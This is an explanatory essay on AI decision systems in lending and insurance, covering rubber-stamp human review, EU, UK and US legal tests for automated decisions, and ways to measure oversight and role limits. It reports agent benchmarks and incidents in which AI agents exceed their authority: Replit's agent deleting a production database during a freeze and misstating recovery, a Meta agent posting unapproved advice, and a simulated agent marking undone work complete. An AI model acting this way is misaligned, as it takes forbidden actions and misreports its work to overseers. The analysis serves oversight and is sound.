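Suppose the bank leaves the decision on the €20,000 loan to an officer and uses its system only as an advisor. This works as long as the officer really decides. But an advisor can become the decision-maker without any change to its software or role definition when the people who receive its recommendations change how they work.

### How an officer stops deciding

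Suppose that when the bank installs the system, each officer handles 24 applications in an eight-hour day. That allows 20 minutes for each, enough to reread the tax returns and bank statements. The system seems reliable, so the bank raises the caseload to 120 a day, which leaves four minutes each. If it later raises the caseload to 960, the officer has 30 seconds for each, enough to read the word "refuse" and the reason beside it, but not two years of bank statements. The bank would need 40 officers to give 960 applications 20 minutes each.

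An officer with too little time can ration it. On a day with 120 files, the officer could spend one minute on each of 102 files and still give the other 18 the full 20 minutes. Even with 960 files, spending 15 seconds on most would leave time to review 12 properly. The easiest way to choose which files get a full review is to use the system's own confidence estimates. But if the system is wrong about the hospital stay and its confidence estimate is high, the officer will spend only 15 seconds on that application.

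The form can also discourage disagreement. Suppose the officer can accept a recommendation with one click, but has to spend ten minutes writing a justification to reject it. At four minutes per file, each disagreement uses up the time for two and a half files. Disagreeing also carries a personal risk, because colleagues will question an officer more about a bad loan granted against the system's advice than about one the system recommended. The bank has good reason to want explanations, but it could ask for a short one whether the officer accepts or rejects the recommendation, such as the page that supports the decision.

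After months of good advice, officers can start accepting a system's recommendations routinely. Training and experience only partly protect them from automation bias, and new officers learn the job from colleagues who hardly open the files. A system defined as an advisor then comes close to being an approver. This is one form of *role drift*, a gap that develops between a system's defined function and what it does in practice.

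### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for a lender to avoid this rule by having a person sign every refusal.

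SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

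The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends heavily on this description of lenders' habits. The same score might not count as a decision if lenders often departed from it.

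The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring and the lender usually couldn't. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain it on SCHUFA, which has the information.

Credit scoring can still be lawful under the judgment. A solely automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

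The ruling applies most directly to the loan case if the bank buys a score from an agency. If the bank's own system recommends refusal, the bank has both the information and the final say, so the gap that worried the judges is smaller. But a recommendation can determine the outcome just as a score can, and if officers almost always followed it, an applicant would have a strong argument that it counts as the decision.

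The relevant figure is how often a recommendation to refuse leads to a refusal. Suppose the system recommends granting 900 loans and refusing 100, and the officers overturn 50 of the recommendations to grant and 2 of the recommendations to refuse. They still refuse 98 of the 100 applicants the system recommended refusing, even though their overall disagreement rate of 5.2% suggests independent judgment.

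### Human involvement in the UK and California

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22, with full effect from 5 February 2026. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The bank may let software decide on most loans, but it must inform applicants about such decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

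The Act doesn't say how much involvement is meaningful, but a minister may settle this by regulation for particular kinds of case. The UK's data protection regulator published draft guidance in March 2026. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, describes adequate review as timely, meaningful, competent and more than a token gesture. An officer with 30 seconds would almost certainly fail that standard. An officer with four minutes might meet it if they opened the bank statements, noticed the hospital bills and were free to change the outcome.

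The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence them. The officer who reviews 960 decisions a day, at 30 seconds each, has that opportunity every time. If this test applied to the bank, it could avoid the rule by providing a reject button, even if nobody had time to use it.

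The hospital bills may also reveal information about the applicant's health. Both the EU and the UK restrict solely automated decisions that rely on health data, and a loan contract alone isn't enough to permit them. The restriction could apply even if the system used the hospital stay to excuse the fall in income. If the bank wants to consider such circumstances, it has a legal reason as well as a practical one to have an officer judge them.

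California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. A system falls outside the definition if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, and consumers will then have a right to learn how the technology contributed to a decision and, in some contexts, to opt out.

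The second requirement matters most for the loan. An officer with 30 seconds may understand the recommendation and have full authority to reject it, but can't analyse the bank statements, so the system would substantially replace the officer's judgment. With four minutes, that depends on whether the officer examines the evidence. The rules may not apply to every loan, because California's privacy law exempts much of the personal information that banks handle under federal financial privacy law. That federal law covers household finance, so the exemption may not cover a loan for the applicant's business.

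### Colorado's broader test

Colorado passed a comprehensive AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), it drops the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the annual impact assessments, but some of the remaining duties apply more directly to individual decisions.

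Colorado's Act covers systems that "materially influence" important decisions, including lending decisions. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example as a score or recommendation. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) emphasises that careful human review doesn't automatically take a system outside the law, unlike in California. A loan officer could study the file for 20 minutes and still be swayed by the recommendation. The Act excludes tools used solely to organise or summarise information for human review, so it probably doesn't cover a system that only extracts income figures.

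If the Act applies, the bank must tell applicants that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of a refusal, it must explain in plain language what part the system played. The applicant may ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, though the bank has to offer this only as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and may not default to the system's output. The attorney general enforces the Act, which gives applicants no new right to sue.

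Influence is hard to prove when the officer and the system agree, because the officer might have refused the loan anyway. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) describes an October proposal to presume material influence if a decision-maker saw a recommendation about the person and the decision matched it. The bank could rebut the presumption with evidence that the officer had independently analysed substantial primary evidence or hadn't consulted the output. National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) reports an earlier option that would also have accepted proof that the officer recorded a judgment before seeing the output.

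At the public hearing on 26 October 2026, some participants objected to treating an output alone as evidence of influence, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). The state adopted final rules in November that may differ from the October draft. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay or prevent enforcement. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask a federal court to block the Act, and the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

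The next table applies the four tests to a refusal that the system recommended. The answers are estimates, because the tests' wording is open to interpretation and three of them are very new.

| When the system's output counts | Officer judges the file for 20 minutes before seeing the recommendation | Officer sees the recommendation and has four minutes | Officer has 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
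| EU: the lender draws strongly on it | Unlikely | Likely if almost every recommendation to refuse leads to a refusal | Very likely |
| UK: no human is meaningfully involved | No | Depends on what the officer examines and can change | Very likely |
| California: it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | No | Only if the officer doesn't analyse the other evidence | Very likely |
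| Colorado: it materially influences the decision | Probably not | Very likely | Very likely |

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. The system checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the treatment acceptable. If it isn't, the system can pass the claim to a company doctor for denial. According to ProPublica, doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

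Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor reportedly denied about 60,000 claims in a month. Even if that doctor did nothing else for 20 eight-hour days, he or she would have spent less than ten seconds on each claim.

Cigna disputed the report, describing PxDx as simple sorting technology, not AI, that helped it pay doctors faster for common and fairly cheap procedures. It also pointed out that the check took place after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care. Patients could still have to pay the bill, however. The 1.2-second figure comes from documents that reporters obtained, and no court has tested it at a trial. If it is accurate, the doctors could not have read the files, but that doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong, since many of the mismatches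 may have been real.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They alleged that Cigna had broken the terms of its own health plans, under which a medical director decides whether treatment is necessary. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the patients' claims and let others continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that Cigna's doctors had failed to review insurance claims. California's SB 1120, which limits the use of software in denying care, didn't take effect until 2025.

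### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

nH Predict, the system in the UnitedHealth case, compares an older patient with similar people in its database to predict how long the patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used it for patients with Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance plans within the US public programme for older people.

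In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, after an earlier target of 3%. On a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours, though the target may have applied to an employee's average and not to each patient. Former employees said they risked discipline if they missed the target. Such a target can turn a prediction into a decision, even if employees have plenty of time, because it penalises them for disagreeing.

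The same month, the families of two patients who had died sued in federal court in Minnesota, in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They alleged that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment and that the tool had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. The company calls it a guide to the care a patient may need, and says coverage is based on the plan's terms and Medicare's criteria.

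The 90% figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, not the system's overall error rate. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. The patients who appeal may be those with the strongest cases. Estimating how many of the remaining denials were wrong would require a random sample of them, and the high reversal rate is a good reason to examine one.

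On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The plan documents described decisions by clinical staff and physicians, so a court could examine whether UnitedHealth had kept that promise and would not have to decide what care Medicare should cover. The case then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. The judge did not rule on whether nH Predict had replaced the doctors or how often it was wrong.

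The majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee investigated separately and reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't show that nH Predict caused it, since the insurer could have changed other practices in those years.

Both lawsuits depend partly on what the insurer promised. If a bank states in its terms that a loan officer decides every application, an applicant refused in 30 seconds might have a contract claim as well as rights under data protection law.

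### Whether human oversight can make matters worse

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibited decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials could overrule the software, and some required officials to be meaningfully involved.

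He argues first that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice, reject right advice, and sometimes make a system's results less fair by overruling it selectively. Alex Albright found, for example, that judges in Kentucky pretrial hearings were more likely to override a recommendation of lenient bail terms when a moderate-risk defendant was Black. He also argues that the policies then legitimise the systems they fail to control. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who signs, and both the agency and the supplier can blame that official when something goes wrong. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone describes the same transfer of blame.

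Green therefore argues that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using one is appropriate at all and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public or its representatives should then be able to review that justification and reject it.

Defenders of human oversight reply that its quality varies and that institutions can measure and improve it. The best evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff could also see other information about the family,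 which probably helped them notice the errors. The study is evidence that reviewers can catch errors, but it covered only one agency and one kind of fault, so it doesn't show that they usually do.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, offer a way to describe such differences. They use signal detection theory, which treats a person's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones as separate from their general willingness to object. A bank that tells its officers to be more sceptical may raise only their willingness to object, so they would reject more bad recommendations but also more good ones. More time, or better access to the original documents, could improve their ability to tell the two apart.

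This reply answers much of the first part of Green's argument, though only for institutions that do the measuring. It also fits his proposal, since he wants evidence that oversight works before an agency relies on it. It doesn't answer his objection to systems that are wrong in principle. In Robodebt, attentive officials might only have made an unlawful method look sounder than it was.

### How to tell whether the officer decides

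The easiest measure of oversight is the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that the officer rejects. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of these that the officer rejects, and f the share of right recommendations that the officer rejects by mistake. Then

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

The bank can observe the left side but none of the three quantities on the right, so very different situations can produce the same rate.

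| Per 1,000 recommendations | Good system, attentive officer | Poor system, inattentive officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations the officer rejects | 9 | 10 |
| Right recommendations the officer rejects | 1 | 0 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 2 | 90 |

A manager who sees only the 1% override rate can't tell whether the system is usually right or the officer isn't checking its recommendations. Setting a minimum override rate wouldn't help, because an inattentive officer could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

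*Response times* also help, but they are better evidence of inattention than of attention. Nobody can read a loan file in 1.2 seconds, but an officer who keeps one open for 20 minutes may not be reading it. Averages also hide how an officer divides time between files, so the bank should compare the time spent on simple files with the time spent on difficult ones, such as those with conflicting documents or months without income. An officer who spends 30 seconds on each kind is probably not examining either.

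*Seeded errors* measure d directly. The bank inserts wrong recommendations whose correct answers it knows and counts how many the officer rejects. Suppose the officers reject 30 of 50, or 60%. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 46% and 74%. The bank can also have a senior officer check the real overrides, which at a rate of 1% are few. If nearly all of them were justified, f is close to zero and the formula gives

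e ≈ override rate / d = 1% / 60% ≈ 1.7%

About 17 in 1,000 recommendations are then wrong, and the officers miss roughly 7 of these. If the officers had rejected only 5 of the 50 seeded errors, the same override rate would imply that 100 in 1,000 recommendations were wrong and that the officers missed 90 of them.

This estimate assumes that officers catch real errors as often as seeded ones. But a recommendation based on an income of €340,000 instead of €34,000 is easier to spot than one that ignores a stay in hospital. How often errors appear matters too. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A bank that fills a test day with errors will therefore make its officers look more vigilant than they usually are.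 If it seeds errors in only 1% of files, it needs 5,000 files to test an officer on 50 errors, which takes about 42 working days at 120 files a day.

Airports test baggage screeners during normal work. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener immediately afterwards that the item was artificial. A bank could test its reviewers the same way by inserting false recommendations into live applications, if its software withdrew each one before any letter went out. The bank should also have someone judge a random sample of accepted recommendations without seeing the system's answer, since this can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to include in the tests.

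These results are useful only if the bank is prepared to act on them. Suppose officers catch 60% of seeded errors when they spend four minutes on each file, and 10% when they spend 30 seconds. The bank can hire more officers or send them fewer files to allow more time per file. If it keeps reviews at 30 seconds, it should treat the system as an approver, with written authority, a limit on total lending and an appeal to somebody who has time to read the file.

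## When a system acts beyond its role

If an officer stops checking recommendations, the bank's advisor system can become the decision-maker without doing anything new. A system can also leave its role through its own actions. Suppose the self-employed applicant's file is missing the November bank statement. The bank's analyst system may ask the applicant for it if an officer agrees, but may not open another customer's file. The applicant's spouse is also a customer, and some of the November payments went into the spouse's account. The system opens that account, finds €2,100 and adds it to the credit file. The figure may be right and nobody has lost money, but the system had no authority to open the account.

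### Three possible faults

The bank needs to know why this happened, because the repair depends on the cause.

*Excess permission* means that the system had access its role didn't need. A technician may have connected it to every customer account when it needed only the documents in one application. The bank should remove the extra access.

An *ambiguous role* can be misread. The definition lets the system read "the documents in the current application". If the applicant's form mentions the spouse's account, a reasonable reader might think those documents include the account's statements. The bank should rewrite the definition.

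In *goal-driven overreach*, the system can correctly apply a clear limit but crosses it anyway to finish the task. It might open the account immediately because asking for the missing statement could take days. Clearer wording probably won't help much, so the bank has to block the action in software or use a system that keeps to its limits.

These faults can combine when ambiguity or pressure leads the system to attempt an action and excess permission lets it succeed. Blocking access to other accounts would prevent a repeat whether the cause was ambiguity or pressure. But some roles need a permission that the system may use only under certain conditions. For example, the analyst must be able to replace a figure that an officer has confirmed, but only if an officer agrees. The bank can't remove that permission, so it has to find out whether ambiguity or pressure led the system to misuse it.

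| Test | Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the system's permissions with the tasks in its role definition | No task requires access to other customers' accounts | Excess permission |
| Ask several officers separately whether the definition allows the action | They disagree | Ambiguous role |
| Repeat the case with the disputed phrase clarified | The system no longer opens the account | Ambiguous role |
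| Repeat the case with the November statement in the file | The system opens the account only when the statement is missing | Goal-driven overreach, if the limit was clear |

The bank should run the last two tests several times, because a model can respond differently to the same file. It shouldn't rely on asking the system why it opened the account, since the model may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with the cause. It would do better to ask the system, in a new session, whether its role allows it to open a spouse's account. If the system reliably answers no but still opens the account whenever a statement is missing, ambiguity about its role is unlikely to be the cause.

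*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the pressures that can push an agent over a limit into 14 types. Some correspond to an ambiguous role, such as an instruction with two plausible readings. Another, where the permitted route takes more steps than an unauthorised shortcut, corresponds to goal-driven overreach. A third possibility, which fits neither fault well, is that an agent processing a large amount of material may lose an early detail that defined the limit. From outside, this looks like goal-driven overreach, because the written instruction was clear. The bank can check what text was in the model's input when it acted. If the limit was missing, the bank can fix the problem by repeating the limit at each step or enforcing it in software.

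### Experiments on keeping to a role

Researchers who study teams of AI agents call this kind of failure "disobey role specification". The term is part of a classification by Cemri and colleagues, which is described in *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring such teams. An agent fails in this way if it deviates from its assigned responsibilities or confuses its role with another agent's. Disobeying the constraints of the task is a separate category. The classification records what an agent did, not why, so any of the three faults could lead to this failure.

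Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents exceed their authority when only their instructions restrain them. They collected 44 documented cases of agents going beyond what a user had asked, then created 286 tasks from them by varying the setting, stakes and pressure. Each task specified the instruction, what would count as finishing, and at least one action that the instruction didn't authorise. The test software didn't block those actions, but every task also had a permitted route. A simulated user answered any questions the agent asked. Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, attempted every task in three *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to its tools, giving 24 combinations and 6,864 runs.

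The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. Unauthorised actions were about as common in runs where the agent completed the task (19.1%). The rate was also nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high reasoning effort (19.1%).

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when an attacker had planted malicious text (17.6%). A bank that protects its system only against malicious text hidden in tax returns would still be exposed to overreach under ordinary pressure.

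Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, so they go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. The rate in everyday work could be much lower. But they may also have missed some unauthorised actions, because they counted only those they had listed in advance.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. But agents may ask more often when a limit is easy to notice, so this doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas a busy loan officer might agree to all of them.

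An AI judge decided which actions counted as unauthorised, and a human checker agreed with it on 97 of 100 runs. One disagreement shows how hard it can be to interpret an ambiguous role. A user had asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human checker thought this went beyond the instruction, while the AI judge considered it useful context.

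Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, created a stronger temptation by giving each of their 648 tasks a permitted route that required some effort and an attractive shortcut that exceeded the agent's authority. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact record the agent needs. The agent can write the email from that record, but it exceeds its role if it also looks through a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The table shows five of the 13 models they tested.

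| Model | Finished the task | Exceeded its authority | Finished without exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |

Ministral-3-14B finished more tasks within its authority than any other model in the test, although the three models ranked below it finished more tasks overall. Llama-4-Maverick rarely exceeded its authority, mostly because it did little of the work.

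Several features of the test may raise these rates. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if two trial models exceeded their authority in at least two of eight runs. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B, later had the highest rate. The limits also came partly from unwritten professional norms, so some of the overreach may be a reasonable reading of an ambiguous role. In 86% of the tasks, at least one of eight models finished without exceeding its authority, so overreach was usually avoidable. But people who examined 20 tasks judged the permitted route workable in only 70% of them. Cao and colleagues call the evaluation a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in normal use.

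Cao and colleagues found that more capable models overstep more, while Zhang and colleagues found no relation between finishing tasks and exceeding authority. The range of models tested probably explains much of this apparent disagreement. Three of Zhang's four models finished about 95% of tasks and the fourth 83%, so there were no weak models that stayed within their limits by doing little. In Cao's test, too, the strongest models that finished about the same share of tasks overreached at widely different rates.

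*ScopeBench* (2026) is the clearest test of goal-driven overreach. Its agents carried out authorised security tests on computer systems, first with no stated limits and then, in a separate trial, with explicit ones. The first trial measured whether an agent could reach the goal, which helps to distinguish agents that respected the limits from those that lacked the skill to cross them. In the second trial, agents could reach the goal only by crossing a limit, so the right response was to stop before doing so. Depending on the model, agents crossed the limit in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. The paper treats these rates as an upper bound for tasks that can be completed within the limits. Models with very similar capability differed significantly in how well they kept to their limits, so a bank can't infer from a model's general ability how it will behave when an application can't be completed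 within the rules.

### A simulated company

In *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran a simulated online shop for weeks at a time, whereas benchmarks usually give one agent one short task. The agents all saw the same business data, but each could propose only the kinds of decision its role allowed. An agent acting as chief executive approved or rejected the proposals, and the simulated market responded the following week.

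Under this arrangement, an agent can know about a problem without having the authority to fix it. The quality engineer could detect a faulty batch of goods, but only the head of supply could stop its sale. The two agents exchanged 1,299 requests and reports. In another case, the head of supply noticed that six products were in stock but switched off in the shop. It wrote to the head of demand, which had the authority to switch them back on and did so in the first week.

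Sometimes work handed from one role to another didn't get done. The head of supply asked the head of demand to withdraw 19 products that had sold out. The head of demand replied with plenty of data, withdrew none of them and marked the task as complete. No agent had exceeded its authority, but the shop kept offering goods it didn't have. Zeng and colleagues also created ten difficult situations, such as a supplier that shipped many defective goods, and ran each twice. The company proposed and approved the right action in 11 of the 20 runs.

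The chief executive rejected 29% of proposals on stock and logistics and 25% of those on advertising and pricing, but only 13% of those on quality problems. Its instructions didn't tell it to be stricter about spending. This suggests it did more than approve everything, but the rejection rates don't show whether it rejected the right proposals. The agents all ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the chief executive may have shared the proposers' blind spots.

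Zeng and colleagues don't report how often agents tried to go beyond their roles, so their experiment can't show whether agents would stay within their roles if only instructions limited them. It does show that dividing authority creates work, because somebody has to make sure that a request reaches the role that can act on it and that the action then happens.

### Replit and Meta

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his permission. He described in public posts how the agent then deleted the application's production database, which held live records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

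During the freeze, the agent's role was at most that of an advisor, which could propose changes for Lemkin to approve. When it deleted the data, it acted as an approver, because its choice took effect without further human action. It could do this because no barrier separated its workspace from the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. In that mode, the software would enforce the agent's role as an advisor.

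Excess permission was clearly part of the cause, since an agent under a freeze doesn't need the power to delete live data. Why the agent used that power is less clear. The instruction was clear, which makes an ambiguous role a less likely explanation, but the agent might have lost track of the instruction. The agent told Lemkin that it had panicked, but its account isn't good evidence, and it also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

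Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes an incident first reported by The Information in 2026. A software engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

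The agent was assigned to help one engineer understand a question, but by posting on the forum it became an advisor to everyone there. Techzine's *AI agent error leads to data breach at Meta* contrasts this with giving the engineer a draft first. The missing limit was a step requiring the engineer's approval before the agent could post. The public accounts don't include the engineer's exact instruction, so we can't tell from them whether the agent misread an unclear request or crossed a clear limit.

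NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, citing The Verge, quotes a different explanation from Meta's spokesperson. The company said that nobody had mishandled user data, that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that the agent had only answered a question. The employee could have prevented the exposure by checking the advice. That is a fair point, since the employee still had to decide whether to follow it. But the agent wasn't authorised to post the answer, and doing so removed the engineer's chance to review the advice first, though the engineer might not have noticed the mistake.

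An agent with no access to sensitive data can still contribute to a leak. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, points out that the Meta agent needed no special access, only a person who trusted it. In November 2026, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* reported that a later Meta agent, Muse, had taken actions without being asked, which led employees to worry that it might be exposing private data.

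### Comparing the log with the permitted process

A bank can look for overreach by comparing its event log with the process it permits. Process analysts call this *conformance checking*. Software matches the recorded steps to the permitted ones and counts the steps that appear only in the log or only in the permitted process.

Suppose the log for one application contains six steps. The system reads the documents, enters the income figures, an officer confirms them, the system replaces one figure, the officer decides on the loan, and the letter goes out. The role definition requires an officer's agreement before the system replaces a confirmed figure, and the log contains no such agreement. That is one deviation. A common way to score the match is

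fitness = 1 − deviations / (steps in the log + steps in the shortest permitted process)

The denominator is the number of deviations there would be if nothing matched. The shortest permitted process has five steps because the system needn't replace any figure. The fitness is therefore 1 − 1/(6 + 5), or about 91%.

A system can score 91% even if it changed the figure that decided the loan, because that change lowers the score by the same amount as a missing note in the file. The bank should therefore set alarms for particular deviations instead of waiting for a low score. The comparison also doesn't show what went wrong. The system may have acted without asking, or the officer may have agreed by telephone and nobody recorded it.

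Conformance checking can miss overreach when the log is incomplete or false. If the system works through an officer's open session, the log records its actions as the officer's. If staff record approvals after the event, as at the company with the discount requests, the log may show a permitted sequence that never took place. When the system chooses the lower of two conflicting figures, the log records only that it entered a figure. MiniCorp's head of demand would also pass a check that tested only whether the task was completed.

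The comparison between a system's action and its role usually happens after the action, too late to recover leaked data. *Maat* (2026) proposes checking earlier, when one agent hands its work to another. Fixed rules compare the first agent's output with its declared role and other requirements before the second agent uses it. The paper acknowledges that there is little public evidence so far for the role check.

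### Expiring permissions and re-authorisation

An expiring permission limits how long excess access lasts. If access ends when the officer closes the file, the analyst can't return to the applicant's documents the following week. But it can still do harm before then. In the test by Cao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accessed data beyond its authority in 54.2% of tasks and continued beyond the intended time in 20.1%. Across the models, most of the excess data collection happened early in the task, when a time limit wouldn't have stopped it.

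An expired instruction can also stay in an agent's memory and still seem to apply, which is one of the pressures that Zhang and colleagues describe. Suppose an officer once told the loan system to include a spouse's income for a joint application. The access granted for that application has expired, but the system may still add the spouse's income to later applications if the figure appears in a document it is allowed to read. Expiry dates also give no protection if a manager renews every permission on 31 December without reviewing any of them.

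*Re-authorisation* requires the bank to decide again whether the evidence supports a system's role. It should do this before it widens the role and whenever something the original decision relied on changes. A change outside the system can be enough, as with the new tax form. In one of Shajari's examples, a severe market disruption could reduce a trading agent's authority to recommending trades, which turns it from an approver into an advisor. New evidence could later restore the authority.

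Some changes should leave the role as it is. Shajari's scheme keeps a record of what each grant of authority depends on. When something changes, the software uses the record to find the grants that might be affected and reassesses only those. If an agent learns from its work, the bank shouldn't assume that the old approval still applies just because the agent has the same name and login.

Suppose the head of retail lending wants to let the analyst recommend whether to grant loans. This exceeds its current ceiling, so good test results alone aren't enough to authorise it. The head would have to sign a new role definition, and a second person would have to confirm the matching permissions. Before either step, the bank should test the system on past files, including some with missing documents and some that it can't complete within its limits.

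Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If the system exceeds its authority in a share r of files, the chance that a test of n files contains no overreach is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives a useful approximation:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

After 300 files without any overreach, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 500 cases a year if the bank receives 50,000 applications annually. The first phase of Utah's prescription pilot covered 250 patients, so even if no renewals were harmful, the true rate of harm could have been as high as 1.2%.

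The calculation assumes that the test files resemble the bank's real ones, so it gives little information about a pressure that nobody included in the test. Re-authorisation also needs something to trigger it. A new model or tax form is easy to notice, but a change log won't show that officers have gradually stopped reading the files. A fixed review date helps only if somebody then measures how the officers work. Shajari also acknowledges that writing a requirement into his framework doesn't guarantee protection if software can't reliably observe or enforce it, and he expects this to be true of many social and ethical requirements.

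## Who is liable when the output is wrong

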